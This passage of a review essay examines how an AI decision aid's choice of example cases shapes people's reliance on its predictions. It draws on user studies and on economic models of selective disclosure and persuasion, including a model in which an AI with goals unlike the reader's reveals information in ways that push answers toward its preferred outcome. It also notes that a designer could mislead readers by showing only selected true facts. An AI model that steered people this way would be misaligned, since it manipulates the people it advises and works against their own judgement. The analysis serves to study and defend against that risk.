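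It is less clear why the new representation helped so much. Its examples don't seem to have looked much closer to the test case. In a separate study, 30 people compared the nearest example of the predicted class from each representation side by side, and chose the human-compatible one 53 percent of the time, which is only just distinguishable from chance. For X-rays the figure was 51.6 percent, which is not distinguishable from chance. A simulated reader trained on the butterfly triplets didn't predict the improvement either. It scored 87.5 percent with neutral support from both of the representations that Liu and colleagues later tested with people.

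The explanation may lie in the examples from the other class, which people did not compare side by side. The two representations also differed in size, at least for the butterflies, where the human-compatible one used 50 numbers per image and the ordinary one used 512. For X-rays, it is unclear how much closer the new representation came to human judgement. Liu and colleagues report its best agreement with people's triplet judgements as 72.2 percent in their text but 60.2 percent in their table, compared with 58.8 percent for the best ordinary one. The evidence for the effect on people's answers is therefore strong, but the proposed reason for it is not well supported.

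Persuasive support scored higher than neutral support in all four comparisons. For X-rays with the ordinary representation, replacing the closest picture from the other class with the furthest one raised accuracy from 63.8 to 77.0 percent, without any data on how people see. Keeping the neutral rule and training on 2,000 human comparisons raised it to 79.1 percent. The scores were almost the same, although the first change pushed people harder towards a label that was nearly always right, while the second gave them examples that worked better as evidence.

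### What a high score leaves out

How much of the 90 percent on X-rays came from following the classifier? With two classes, following a right prediction and rejecting a wrong one both give the correct answer. Let a be the probability that the model is right, and p the probability that the person gives the answer the display favours. Then

accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Setting a to 0.97 and accuracy to 0.90 gives p = (0.90 − 0.03) / 0.94, or about 0.93. In 1,000 X-rays, the model would be right on 970, and people would follow it on about 898 of those. It would be wrong on the other 30, and people would reject its answer on about two of them. So nearly all of the 900 correct answers come from agreeing with an accurate model.

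If the same display influenced people just as strongly but the model were right only 70 percent of the time, people's accuracy would fall to about 67 percent. Neutral support gave 79.1 percent accuracy in the X-ray study, and persuasive support would beat that only if the model were right more than about 84 percent of the time.

This arithmetic is illustrative, and Liu and colleagues did not measure its result. It assumes that people follow the push equally often whether the model is right or wrong, and that neutral accuracy stays at 79.1 percent however inaccurate the model is. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

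The butterfly results contradict the first one. Under the formula, accuracy cannot exceed the model's 97.5 percent, yet people scored 97.8 percent. Thirty people judging 40 images give 1,200 answers, of which about 1,173 were right. The classifier got one image wrong, so if everyone had followed the display every time, 1,170 answers would have been right. At least three people must therefore have answered that image correctly despite the display, which is not surprising, because some people can tell a butterfly from a moth without help.

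The X-ray results fit many different rates of resistance. Each row of the next table gives 90 percent accuracy with a model that is right 97 percent of the time:

| Share of the model's errors that people catch | Accuracy if the model is right 70% of the time | Model accuracy needed to beat neutral support |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the equal-p assumption) | 67% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 82% |
| 50% | 79% | 71% |

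We can't tell from the experiment which row is correct. The classifier made so few errors on the test set that how people handled them barely affects the overall score. The total would be the same if people caught every mistake and followed 90 percent of the correct predictions, or caught none and followed 93 percent. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the cases the classifier got wrong, though for the butterflies a separate figure would have meant little because there was only one such image.

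The second assumption probably makes neutral support look too good. Neutral support takes its examples from the model's representation, and a worse model's representation is likely to give worse neighbours. If neutral accuracy dropped by half a point for every point the model lost, persuasive support would stay ahead until the model's accuracy fell to about 66 percent. I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these thresholds, but they show that the advantage of persuasive support in these studies depends on having a good model. The studies tested it only with very good ones.

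Liu (2024) suggests fitting the selection rule to the model in *Empowering Humans with Machines*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the 2023 study. A designer might encourage people to rely on an AI system that performs well, and on their own intuition when it performs badly. A break-even point is one way to make this suggestion precise, but the designer would need to know how accurate the model is where people actually use it, and that accuracy can drop. In other experiments in the dissertation, the AI's performance fell by about 10 percent in predicting reoffending and by about 7 percent in classifying biographies when the test cases differed from the training data, for example because the defendants were younger. After such a drop, a persuasive display would still encourage people to rely on the AI as strongly as before.

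### How far the results reach

No group in either study worked without examples, so we don't know how well the participants would have done on their own. Random examples can't replace that comparison, since a random pair can also mislead. No group saw only the classifier's answer either, so we don't know whether persuasive examples do anything that a plain recommendation does not.

The participants were also laypeople working quickly for about ten dollars an hour. Liu and colleagues expect the human-compatible representation to help experts too, but say that the size of the effect may vary with what experts already know. Both tasks had two classes and two examples. With ten skin diseases, there would be no single "other class" from which to choose the furthest example. The network was a ResNet-18, which was a small image model in 2022 and is very small now. A stronger model might make fewer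 errors, but the results for the ordinary representation show that better classification alone would not make people see its neighbours as similar.

No direct replication appears to have been published as of October 2026. Liu's dissertation reports the same experiments and adds no new ones. The closest follow-up on selection rules is *PCNN*, where 60 people judged bird classifications more accurately with examples from several likely species (64.6 percent) than with examples from only the most likely one (54.6 percent). However, they also saw the model's prediction.

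*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) also tunes image models on triplets, but improves the method by accounting for people's uncertainty. The loss that Liu and colleagues use gives one person's near-random choice the same weight as a choice everyone would make. The 2024 method estimates how likely people are to give each answer and trains the model on those probabilities. This could matter for chest X-rays, where laypeople's comparisons probably include many near-guesses, but the effect of a better-fitting representation on people's decisions still has to be tested.

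*A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) draws on medical literature instead of crowdworkers. When one published case report cites another, the two patients often share something clinically important. The dataset starts from these citations and collects 86,144 pairs of similar images from 56,013 case reports. This kind of similarity may suit doctors better, since two images can show the same disease but look different to an untrained eye. For the same reason, it could be useless to a layperson who picks the closer-looking picture.

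*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test with doctors. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors, ten specialists and six residents, looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. Each doctor gave a first diagnosis and then saw three similar past cases with known answers, two that agreed with the diagnosis and one that didn't. The system made no prediction of its own. It measured similarity with the formula that had best matched human ratings in an earlier study, so it addressed the same problem as Liu and colleagues without training a new representation.

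The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8 percent before the examples to 80.9 percent after, which is not statistically significant. They changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse. If each change were equally likely to be for the better or the worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the residents did, yet the residents rated the examples as more useful.

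These effects are much smaller than the 35-point difference among crowdworkers judging butterflies. Doctors bring their own knowledge to an X-ray, and these doctors had already committed to an answer before they saw any examples. The display also gave them two cases supporting that answer and only one against it, which may have made them less willing to change it. Cabitza and colleagues did not test persuasive support, so we don't know from this study whether a distant example from the other class would have influenced the doctors more.

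## What a reader can infer from examples someone else chose

An X-ray display shows two past cases from an archive of about 1,900. The designer of the selection rule could have shown many other pairs, so the choice of this pair is itself informative, at least to a reader who knows the rule. Economists study this problem with a simple model in which a sender holds many true items and chooses a few to show a reader, who then has to estimate or decide something. The sender can't forge items. Here the items are labelled examples, and the sender is whoever designed the rule.

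A naive reader treats the examples as if the sender had drawn them at random, while a sophisticated reader takes into account how the sender chose them. The similarity-choice reader, who picks the label of the closer picture, is naive in this sense.

### The highest of nine

Suppose the reader wants to know how well a drug works, and each item is the result of one small trial. Each result equals the drug's true effect plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The sender has n results and shows only the highest.

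The highest of n results has an average error of (n − 1)/(n + 1). With nine results that is 0.8, because the nine errors divide the range from −1 to 1 into ten gaps that average 0.2 each, and the highest error is one gap below the top. A naive reader, who takes the highest result at face value, therefore overestimates by 0.8 on average.

A reader who knows that the sender shows the highest of nine subtracts 0.8. The remaining uncertainty is the spread of the highest error around its average, which has a standard deviation of

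2/(n + 1) × √(n/(n + 2))

or about 0.18 for nine results. A single result drawn at random would leave a spread of 0.58, and the average of all nine would leave 0.19. So one hand-picked result, read correctly, is slightly more informative than the average of the whole set. This works because the errors stop abruptly at 1, and the highest of nine is usually just below that limit.

The harm in this example comes entirely from not knowing the rule, and partial knowledge may not help much. A reader who thinks the sender had three results subtracts 0.5 and is still 0.3 too high. A reader who knows that the result is either the highest or the lowest, but not which, cannot usefully correct for it and faces a typical error of 0.82, larger than with a random result. A reader can also correct when no correction is needed. If the sender ran only one trial and reported it honestly, subtracting 0.8 leaves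 the reader 0.8 too low.

From a neutral pair of X-rays, a reader who knows the rule can also learn that no other past normal or pneumonia case is closer to the new X-ray, by the classifier's measure, than the one shown from the same class. Under persuasive support, this reader learns from the far picture only that every other case in its class is closer, so the main thing left to learn is the predicted label. A sophisticated reader would therefore treat the persuasive display as a recommendation and trust it as far as the classifier's record deserves. On the number line, the naive reader answered "normal" 98 percent of the time. A sophisticated reader who knew that the classifier was right on 70 percent of such cases, and had nothing else to go on, would put the chance of "normal" at 70 percent.

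### Why senders choose extreme items

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, consider a sender and a reader who both want the reader's action to follow the truth, but the sender would like it shifted by a fixed amount. For example, a health official may want people to wear masks a little more often than they would choose to if they had the official's facts. The sender shows one true item, or anecdote, and the reader knows which way the sender leans.

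If the reader expects no slant, the sender can shift the reader's action by showing an anecdote that is a little too high. Once the reader expects this slant and subtracts it, an unslanted anecdote would leave the reader too low, so the sender slants further. But anecdotes are scarcer far from the truth, so slanting further also makes the reader's action more erratic. This hurts the sender too, so the escalation stops when more slant isn't worth the lost precision.

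Haghtalab and colleagues derive a condition for equilibrium. Suppose the sender aims at a point r above the truth and shows the closest anecdote available, which is on average δ above the truth. The two sides are in equilibrium when r − δ equals the difference between their preferences. Where anecdotes are plentiful, the sender almost always finds one near the target, so r and δ are nearly the same. They differ noticeably only towards the edge of the distribution, so even a small difference in preferences leads the sender to aim there.

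The effect is strong in the drug trials. If the sender knows the truth and wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too high, the condition gives an average slant of 0.79, almost as much as if the sender always showed the highest result. If the sender wants the estimate to be only 0.01 too high, the slant is still 0.64.

Slanted selection doesn't change the reader's estimate on average, because the reader subtracts the slant. If the sender stopped slanting, the reader would still subtract, and the estimate would be off in the opposite direction. The slant does make the estimate less precise, by an amount that depends on the shape of the errors. The table shows the spread that remains after the reader's correction, as a share of the spread of one random item. In the last column, the sender knows the truth and shows the item closest to it.

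| Shape of the errors | Highest of 9 | Highest of 1,000 | Closest of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, between fixed limits | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| Normal (the bell curve) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Laplace (fat-tailed) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the bell curve and more very large errors. With errors of this kind, a bigger collection makes the most extreme item more extreme but no more predictable, so the reader gains nothing from the sender's extra knowledge. An aligned sender with two anecdotes would leave a spread of 0.50, much better than the 0.91 from a slanted expert with a thousand. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore conclude that a reader may do better with a poorly informed sender who shares their preferences. With normal errors, a knowledgeable expert eventually becomes the better sender, however slanted, but needs nine anecdotes to match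 an aligned sender with two.

These comparisons favour the aligned sender by assuming that the sender already knows the truth from another source and can tell which anecdote is closest to it. A sender with two anecdotes and no other information couldn't tell, so the anecdote the reader received would vary as much as one chosen at random.

The slant disappears if the sender can commit to a rule in advance and the reader knows the rule. The best rule for both of them is then the one that leaves the least spread in the reader's estimate. When there are many anecdotes and their errors are normal or Laplace, that rule is to show the anecdote closest to the sender's own best estimate. Fixing a rule in advance is easy in software, since the rule is part of the program, but giving readers a way to know the rule is harder.

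### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

Knowing the rule does not always protect the reader. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender design the evidence itself, not just pick from a fixed collection. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full outcome, whatever it is.

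If 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, a judge who convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent will acquit everyone when there is no investigation. After a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. To the judge, each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

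The judge isn't making a mistake by convicting, because acquitting would be no better given what she has seen. But she gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted all 100 defendants, she would be right about 70 of them. With the investigation she is also right about 70, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 are innocent.

The result in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model depends on the prosecutor being committed to reporting whatever his investigation finds. If he could report guilt every time, he would, and the judge would ignore his reports. A selection rule fixed in software meets this condition better than a human advocate does. But the judge in the model also sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, whereas a doctor rarely sees the code that picks the examples.

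A pair of real cases, one near and one far, can carry the same kind of signal. Suppose that 30 percent of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, that a doctor treats when the chance of pneumonia is at least 50 percent, and that a supplier wants more people treated. The supplier could make the pneumonia example look closer for every patient who has it and for three in seven of those who don't. A doctor who knew this rule would still treat 60 percent of patients. A naive doctor would be easier to persuade, because the supplier could make the pneumonia example look closer for everyone.

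In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much a reader can get from an AI system with different aims when the task is a set of yes-or-no questions. The reader wants to get as many right as possible, while the AI's objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. The AI has access to the correct answers and commits to a rule for what it reveals. The reader knows that rule and how likely each combination of correct answers is beforehand, and draws the correct conclusions from both.

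Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human's expected score with the AI can be at most 1.5 times the expected score without it. If there are n questions and the unaided score is R, the score with the AI is at most (n + R)/2. Someone who would get 6 out of 10 alone can reach at most 8, and someone who would get 8 can reach at most 9. The proof uses the fact that any such AI can draw a second set of answers at random from the same distribution and reveal both sets without saying which is true. Wherever either set has a "yes", the human has no reason to prefer "no". This guarantees the AI a certain number of "yes" answers, and any rule that is best for the AI must get at least as many. The more "yes" answers the AI gets beyond the true ones, the fewer questions the human can get right.

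The bound is a ceiling on the human's gain, though the title uses the word "guarantees", and the actual gain may be zero. It is zero whenever the answers are independent, even if the AI chooses, from the rules that are best for itself, the one that is best for the human. When the answers are linked, the human can gain, because the AI can't always push one answer towards "yes" without revealing something about another. In one six-question example, the human's score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. No case reaches exactly 1.5. By the formula, that would require a human who gets only half the answers right alone, so every answer would be as likely to be "yes" as "no". The AI could then get a "yes" to every question by revealing nothing, and the human would gain nothing. The model also assumes a single AI, questions of equal value, and a human who reasons perfectly about a known rule,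 so it describes the best case for the reader.

Readers who don't know the rule may still learn it from experience. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025, preliminary draft) replaces the all-knowing judge with one who sees only a limited record of past messages and what proved true. Suppose she knows whether ten past defendants the investigation pointed to were guilty. If half of such defendants are guilty in the long run, there is a 38 percent chance that fewer than five of the ten were, in which case she would stop convicting on this evidence. The prosecutor does better with a stricter investigation. If 70 percent of the defendants it points to are guilty, the chance that she ignores it falls to 5 percent. He then wins convictions in an average of 41 percent of cases instead of 37, and the judge is right 86 percent of the time instead of 70.

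A longer record would let the prosecutor return to weaker evidence without losing the reader's trust. More data helps the reader if the sender's rule stays fixed, but the sender can change the rule as the record grows. Sood and Best find that in many such problems a limited record serves the reader best. But with a short record, even a sender who fully shares the reader's aims may lump a rare condition together with a common one, because the reader has too few past cases to learn a separate message for the rare one.

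### Noticing what is missing

An older line of theory suggests that readers can infer more from what is left out. In separate 1981 papers, as summarised by Haghtalab and colleagues, Grossman and Milgrom considered a seller who can't lie about a product but can stay silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 50, every seller above 50 will speak up. The products of silent sellers then average 25, so every seller above 25 speaks up too. The argument repeats until only the seller of the worst product stays silent, so buyers can infer its quality from the silence.

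Milgrom considered a seller who has many facts but can show only a fixed number. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a buyer who expects this can infer that the rest are no better. The same reasoning applies to a display that shows three pneumonia cases and no normal ones, if the reader knows that the designer could have included a normal case. Later work showed that this reasoning fails when the reader can't tell whether the sender had other evidence to withhold. For example, a reader shown a normal X-ray that only loosely resembles the case at hand doesn't know whether the archive held a closer match.

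Laboratory experiments suggest that many people don't make these inferences even when they have everything they need. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Enke asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

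Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the other five numbers are 110, 130, 150, 50 and 90. The computer shows 110, 130 and 150, so the four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70. Counting each as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, which in this case is the true average of all six.

A control group had the same information, except that a 70 or a 130 appeared on the screen in place of each hidden number. The group that had to infer the hidden numbers gave clearly more biased estimates. For 60 percent of participants, the most typical answer was either fully correct or fully naive, meaning the plain average of the numbers on the screen. Among those whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87 percent were one or the other.

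Enke's further experiments suggest that people often neglected the hidden numbers because those numbers didn't come to mind at all, rather than because the correction was too hard. Many people still averaged the visible numbers when the computer chose them at random and there was no selection to correct for. In another comparison, anyone who had guessed "above" could tell that each hidden number was 70, so the correction was equally easy throughout. People still neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were awkward to add up, even though they spent longer on the task. A short on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers reduced the neglect by about half. If this explanation is right, a doctor busy comparing two difficult images may be especially unlikely to wonder which images are missing. A reminder might help, but Enke's participants knew what the hidden numbers could be,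 and few people know what is in an archive of X-rays.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument about silence more directly, with senders who could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended on how they expected readers to react. On average, their expectations were accurate. Many readers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone using a decision aid may not get that feedback, since the correct answer can arrive weeks later or not at all.

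### Designing for naive readers

If many readers ignore the fact that examples were selected, a well-meaning designer can plan for it. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that picks a few facts about the case itself, such as lines from a job application, instead of past cases. The designer and the reader want the same thing, and the only obstacle is that the reader has time for just a few facts.

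A rule for choosing what to show can work perfectly for a sophisticated reader and very badly for a naive one. Suppose each case has two numbers, the first either 0 or 1 and the second either 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The screen has room for only one number, so an algorithm shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated reader can always use this rule to work out the hidden number. For example, if the first number is shown and is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0. A naive reader infers nothing about the hidden number and guesses its average, which is 4.5 when the second number is hidden. The naive reader's squared error averages 10.25 over all cases, but it would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second number.

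Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. Under any fixed rule for choosing which facts to show, a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one. A rule that works for naive readers therefore works for sophisticated readers too, though a different rule may serve the sophisticated readers much better. The best rule for naive readers is also much easier to find, because the computer can try each small set of facts and see which leads to the best decision. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the computer can show only one fact, which means that no efficient general method is known.

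They also ran a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each described by 44 characteristics including its price. The simulated reader estimated the price and the other characteristics from a few that the algorithm revealed. When the algorithm chose up to ten characteristics for each home to improve the reader's estimates as much as possible, the error fell by more than half. The error was also lower than when the reader saw all 43 characteristics other than the price. More facts can make a naive reader's estimate worse, because some true features of an unusual home may suggest the wrong price.

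Selection can help people who never think about how the examples were chosen, as long as the designer wants them to be right. The same search would work equally well for a designer who wanted a particular answer, and a naive reader would not notice the difference. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive people by showing only true facts but leaving out the most relevant ones.

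### When suspicion costs the sender

Selection can hurt the party that selects when readers take it into account. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who puts forward one of several possible policies and a responder who accepts or rejects it. In the model, "cherry-picking" means proposing one's own favourite policy even though it harms the responder, and no stated rule forbids it.

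In the main example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the responder, so both benefit if x is below 2. The values of x are random and average 1, and 86 percent of them are below 2. A responder who can't evaluate policies would accept one chosen at random. But if the proposer always picks his favourite, the responder faces the highest-of-n problem again. The highest x averages 1.83 out of three policies and 2.08 out of four, so the responder does better to refuse when the proposer has four or more to choose from.

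Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal. That chance restrains the proposer, who offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84 percent of the time. Even so, a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only about 17 percent of the time, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to offer worse policies. Overall, just 34 percent of proposals succeed.

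The proposer's average payoff is 0.58. It would be 1.47 if he could commit to proposing only policies that benefit both sides, and 0.90 if the policy were chosen at random. Both sides can also gain when the responder is more likely to be able to judge the proposal, because more good proposals are then accepted.

The model is about policies rather than examples, and its uninformed responder cannot see the proposal, whereas a doctor can at least look at the X-rays. But a supplier of decision aids could face a similar problem. If doctors suspect that the examples were picked to win them over, they may discount even a fair selection. An honest supplier would then have a commercial reason to choose examples by a rule that doctors can check.

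## How examples change reliance on right and wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues hid the classifier's prediction in their experiments, but many decision aids show the model's prediction alongside a few past cases. The person then has to decide whether to believe the prediction in each case. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well examples help with that decision.

### Following more and judging better

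Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. People who see only its predictions follow 60 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They answer 70 cases correctly, 60 by following right predictions and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. Displays A and B each add examples and raise the total to 77.

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct answers | Correct answers if the model is right on only 50 |
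|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 | 62.5 |
| Display A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 77 | 57.5 |
| Display B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 77 | 72.5 |

Display A makes people follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. The odds of following a prediction are the number of predictions followed divided by the number rejected. With display A, these odds rise from 3 to 9 for right predictions and from 1 to 3 for wrong ones. Both triple, so people get no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Display B hardly changes how often people follow the model overall (71 times instead of 70), but it changes which predictions they follow.

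A simple measure of discrimination is the odds that people rely on a right prediction divided by the odds that they rely on a wrong one. This ratio is 3 for both the prediction alone and display A, and 7.4 for display B. Persuasive support affects reliance in the same way as display A. The two displays look equally good until the model gets worse, and then display A leaves people worse off than having no examples.

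### Two neighbours and their true answers

The most detailed evidence comes from a small study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The models were right on 80.8 percent of income test cases and 75.4 percent of biographies, but the researchers deliberately included extra errors, so the model was right on 10 of the 16 cases participants saw.

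Participants first answered all 16 cases alone, then answered them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation used a bar chart or highlighted words to show how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two nearest neighbours from the training set, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The search ignored class, so the two neighbours could belong to the same class or to different ones.

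On the income task, accuracy rose from 61.1 percent when people worked alone to 71.1 percent with examples. On the biographies, it rose from 60.0 to 71.2 percent. With feature explanations, accuracy was 60.6 and 64.4 percent. The whole difference between the two kinds of explanation came from cases the model got wrong. In Chen and colleagues' counts, combined across both tasks, people answered correctly on 87.7 percent of the cases the model got right, whichever explanation they saw. On the cases it got wrong, they answered correctly 43.6 percent of the time with examples and 20.5 percent with feature explanations. Working alone on the same cases, the same people had scored 48.7 and 39.7 percent respectively.

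Because the income task has only two answers, these counts also give the discrimination measure. It rose from 2.2 when people answered alone to 6.1 when the same people answered the same cases with examples. With feature explanations, it fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4. So the examples worked like display B and the feature explanations roughly like display A. But the income figures for each kind of explanation rest on 39 wrong predictions seen by 13 people. Also, no group saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain on right predictions may have come from the prediction itself.

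The study's stronger claim is that people with examples beat both unaided people and the model. They scored 71 percent against the model's 62.5 percent, but they came out ahead only because the study included so many model errors. If people responded the same way to a model with its normal error rate, they would score about 81 percent on income and 76 percent on biographies, which is what the models score alone.

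### What people did with the neighbours

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and identified three ways they came to override the model. Some had a strong hunch about the answer, like the participant who knew that private truck drivers can earn well and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Others disagreed with how the model seemed to weigh the features, and others noticed signs that a particular prediction was unreliable.

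Feature explanations interfered with people's intuitions. On the income task, participants who had been right on their own switched to a wrong prediction eight times after seeing the bar chart, and in five of those cases they said they had only a weak sense of the answer. The examples appeared beside the case, so people could read the case first and form a view. They could also learn from the neighbouring examples. One participant rejected the label "teacher" because both neighbouring biographies were of professors and, like the new one, mentioned sophisticated art venues.

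This independence also meant that people corrected fewer of their own mistakes. When they had answered wrongly on their own and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 62 percent of the time with examples, compared with 71 percent with feature explanations.

The clearest sign that a prediction was unreliable was that the model had also been wrong about the neighbouring examples. The table, again based on the published counts for both tasks, shows how often people answered correctly with each kind of display.

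| The model's record on the two neighbours | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 87 of 93 (94%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Right on one | 27 of 37 (73%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Wrong on both | never occurred | 20 of 23 (87%) |

When the model had wrongly predicted both neighbours, its prediction for the new case was always wrong too, and people nearly always acted on this warning. But fewer than a third of the model's errors came with two wrongly predicted neighbours. In another 33 cases, the model had been right about both neighbours but wrong about the new case, and people rarely caught the error.

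Chen and colleagues remark that mixed neighbours did not seem a strong enough signal to make people reject the model. People had no reason to reject it because of one wrongly predicted neighbour, since this happened in 28 percent of the right predictions and 28 percent of the wrong ones.

The warning also depends on the model making mistakes on the cases in its own archive. A model that has largely memorised its training cases will be right about nearly every neighbour, even if it often fails on new cases. A designer could avoid this by drawing neighbours from labelled cases that the model did not train on.

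### Why other studies find no benefit

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested a similar display on a much larger group and found no measurable effect. In their study, 288 people in six groups approved or rejected loan applications, each described by eleven attributes. The model was right on about 83 percent of its test set and on five of the eight loans in the main session. One group worked without the model. Another saw its prediction, confidence and test accuracy, and the other four also saw an explanation. One of these four was given examples as the explanation and saw the three most similar past applications, with the attributes that differed from the new application highlighted.

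When the model stated high confidence, the odds that people followed its prediction were about 3.4 times as high, and the researchers found no sign that the type of explanation changed this effect. They report results for each loan averaged over the explanation types, so the effect of the examples can't be separated out. On average, people followed the three wrong predictions more often (77 percent of the time) than the five right ones (69 percent). They followed one confident error, on a loan that should have been rejected, 85 percent of the time.

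Cau and Spano expected participants with a high need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone likes mental effort, to make better use of explanations. However, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decision than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

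*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) used an even harder task. 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell shares, using a model that predicted whether the price would be higher in a week. The model was right on about 71 percent of test cases, but the study showed right and wrong predictions equally often. The example display listed the three most similar past days with their market indicators. When the model's confidence was high, people made the right decision 43.0 percent of the time with examples, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 52.5 percent with feature contributions and 50.5 percent with rules.

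Cau and Spano later cite this experiment as evidence that examples make people rely more on a confident but wrong model than other explanations do. The experiment supports this claim only weakly. In the original regression, none of the terms for examples is statistically significant. The estimated odds of agreeing with a confident wrong prediction were higher with examples than with feature contributions, about the same as with rules, and a third lower than with no explanation. The estimates also imply that people who saw a confident prediction without any explanation decided correctly only about 37 percent of the time.

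Van der Waa and colleagues provide better evidence that examples can cause overreliance. According to the passage quoted by Dodge (2022) in *Position*, they found that examples and rules both seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and that neither improved performance. This matches the pattern of display A.

Part of the conflict probably comes from whether the displays included the true answers. Chen and colleagues showed the model's prediction and the true answer for each neighbour, while the loan and trading displays showed only the prediction. Without the true answers, users can see that the model's predictions vary among similar cases, but not whether any of them were wrong. If all three neighbours match, they look like past successes, even though their labels come from the model whose answer is in doubt. No study has varied this detail alone, so the explanation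 is plausible but untested.

The selection rule matters for the same reason. When the search ignores class, as in the income and biography study, the neighbours' labels agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones, so people can use the amount of agreement to judge how hard a case is. Under justification, the examples always agree with the prediction, so their agreement is uninformative. Under neutral support, the examples always disagree, so any warning has to come from how closely each one matches the case.

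The tasks differed as well. Most people have some idea of what a professor's biography sounds like, but few novices know what a share price will do next week, and comparing four rows of market indicators is hard. Cau and colleagues suggest that examples would work better with images, where people can judge similarity at a glance. In a related pair of experiments on images and text, *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), people relied mainly on the image or text itself and were usually overconfident in their choices, and examples can't correct much if people make up their minds before looking at them.

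### Doctors and trust

Doctors also misjudge when to follow a model. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors recruited online diagnosed 30 invented patients from written symptoms, choosing from four possible diagnoses for each patient. They made a first diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, and made a final diagnosis. They then learned the correct answer and rated how much they trusted the AI. The AI was right 71 percent of the time, while the doctors working alone were right on 74 percent of the cases.

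The researchers counted only the cases in which the AI disagreed with the doctor's first diagnosis. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Higher trust therefore mainly made doctors more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

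Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the advice to the user's trust, showing reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent and improved accuracy by up to 20 percent. The reasons were written arguments rather than past cases, but a similar case with a different diagnosis could also serve as a reason against the AI's answer. The result suggests that such a case would help a doctor with high trust in the AI more than one with low trust.

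In the skin-cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, clinicians gained more from a simpler aid, the model's probability for each diagnosis, than from images of similar past lesions.

### More confidence without more accuracy

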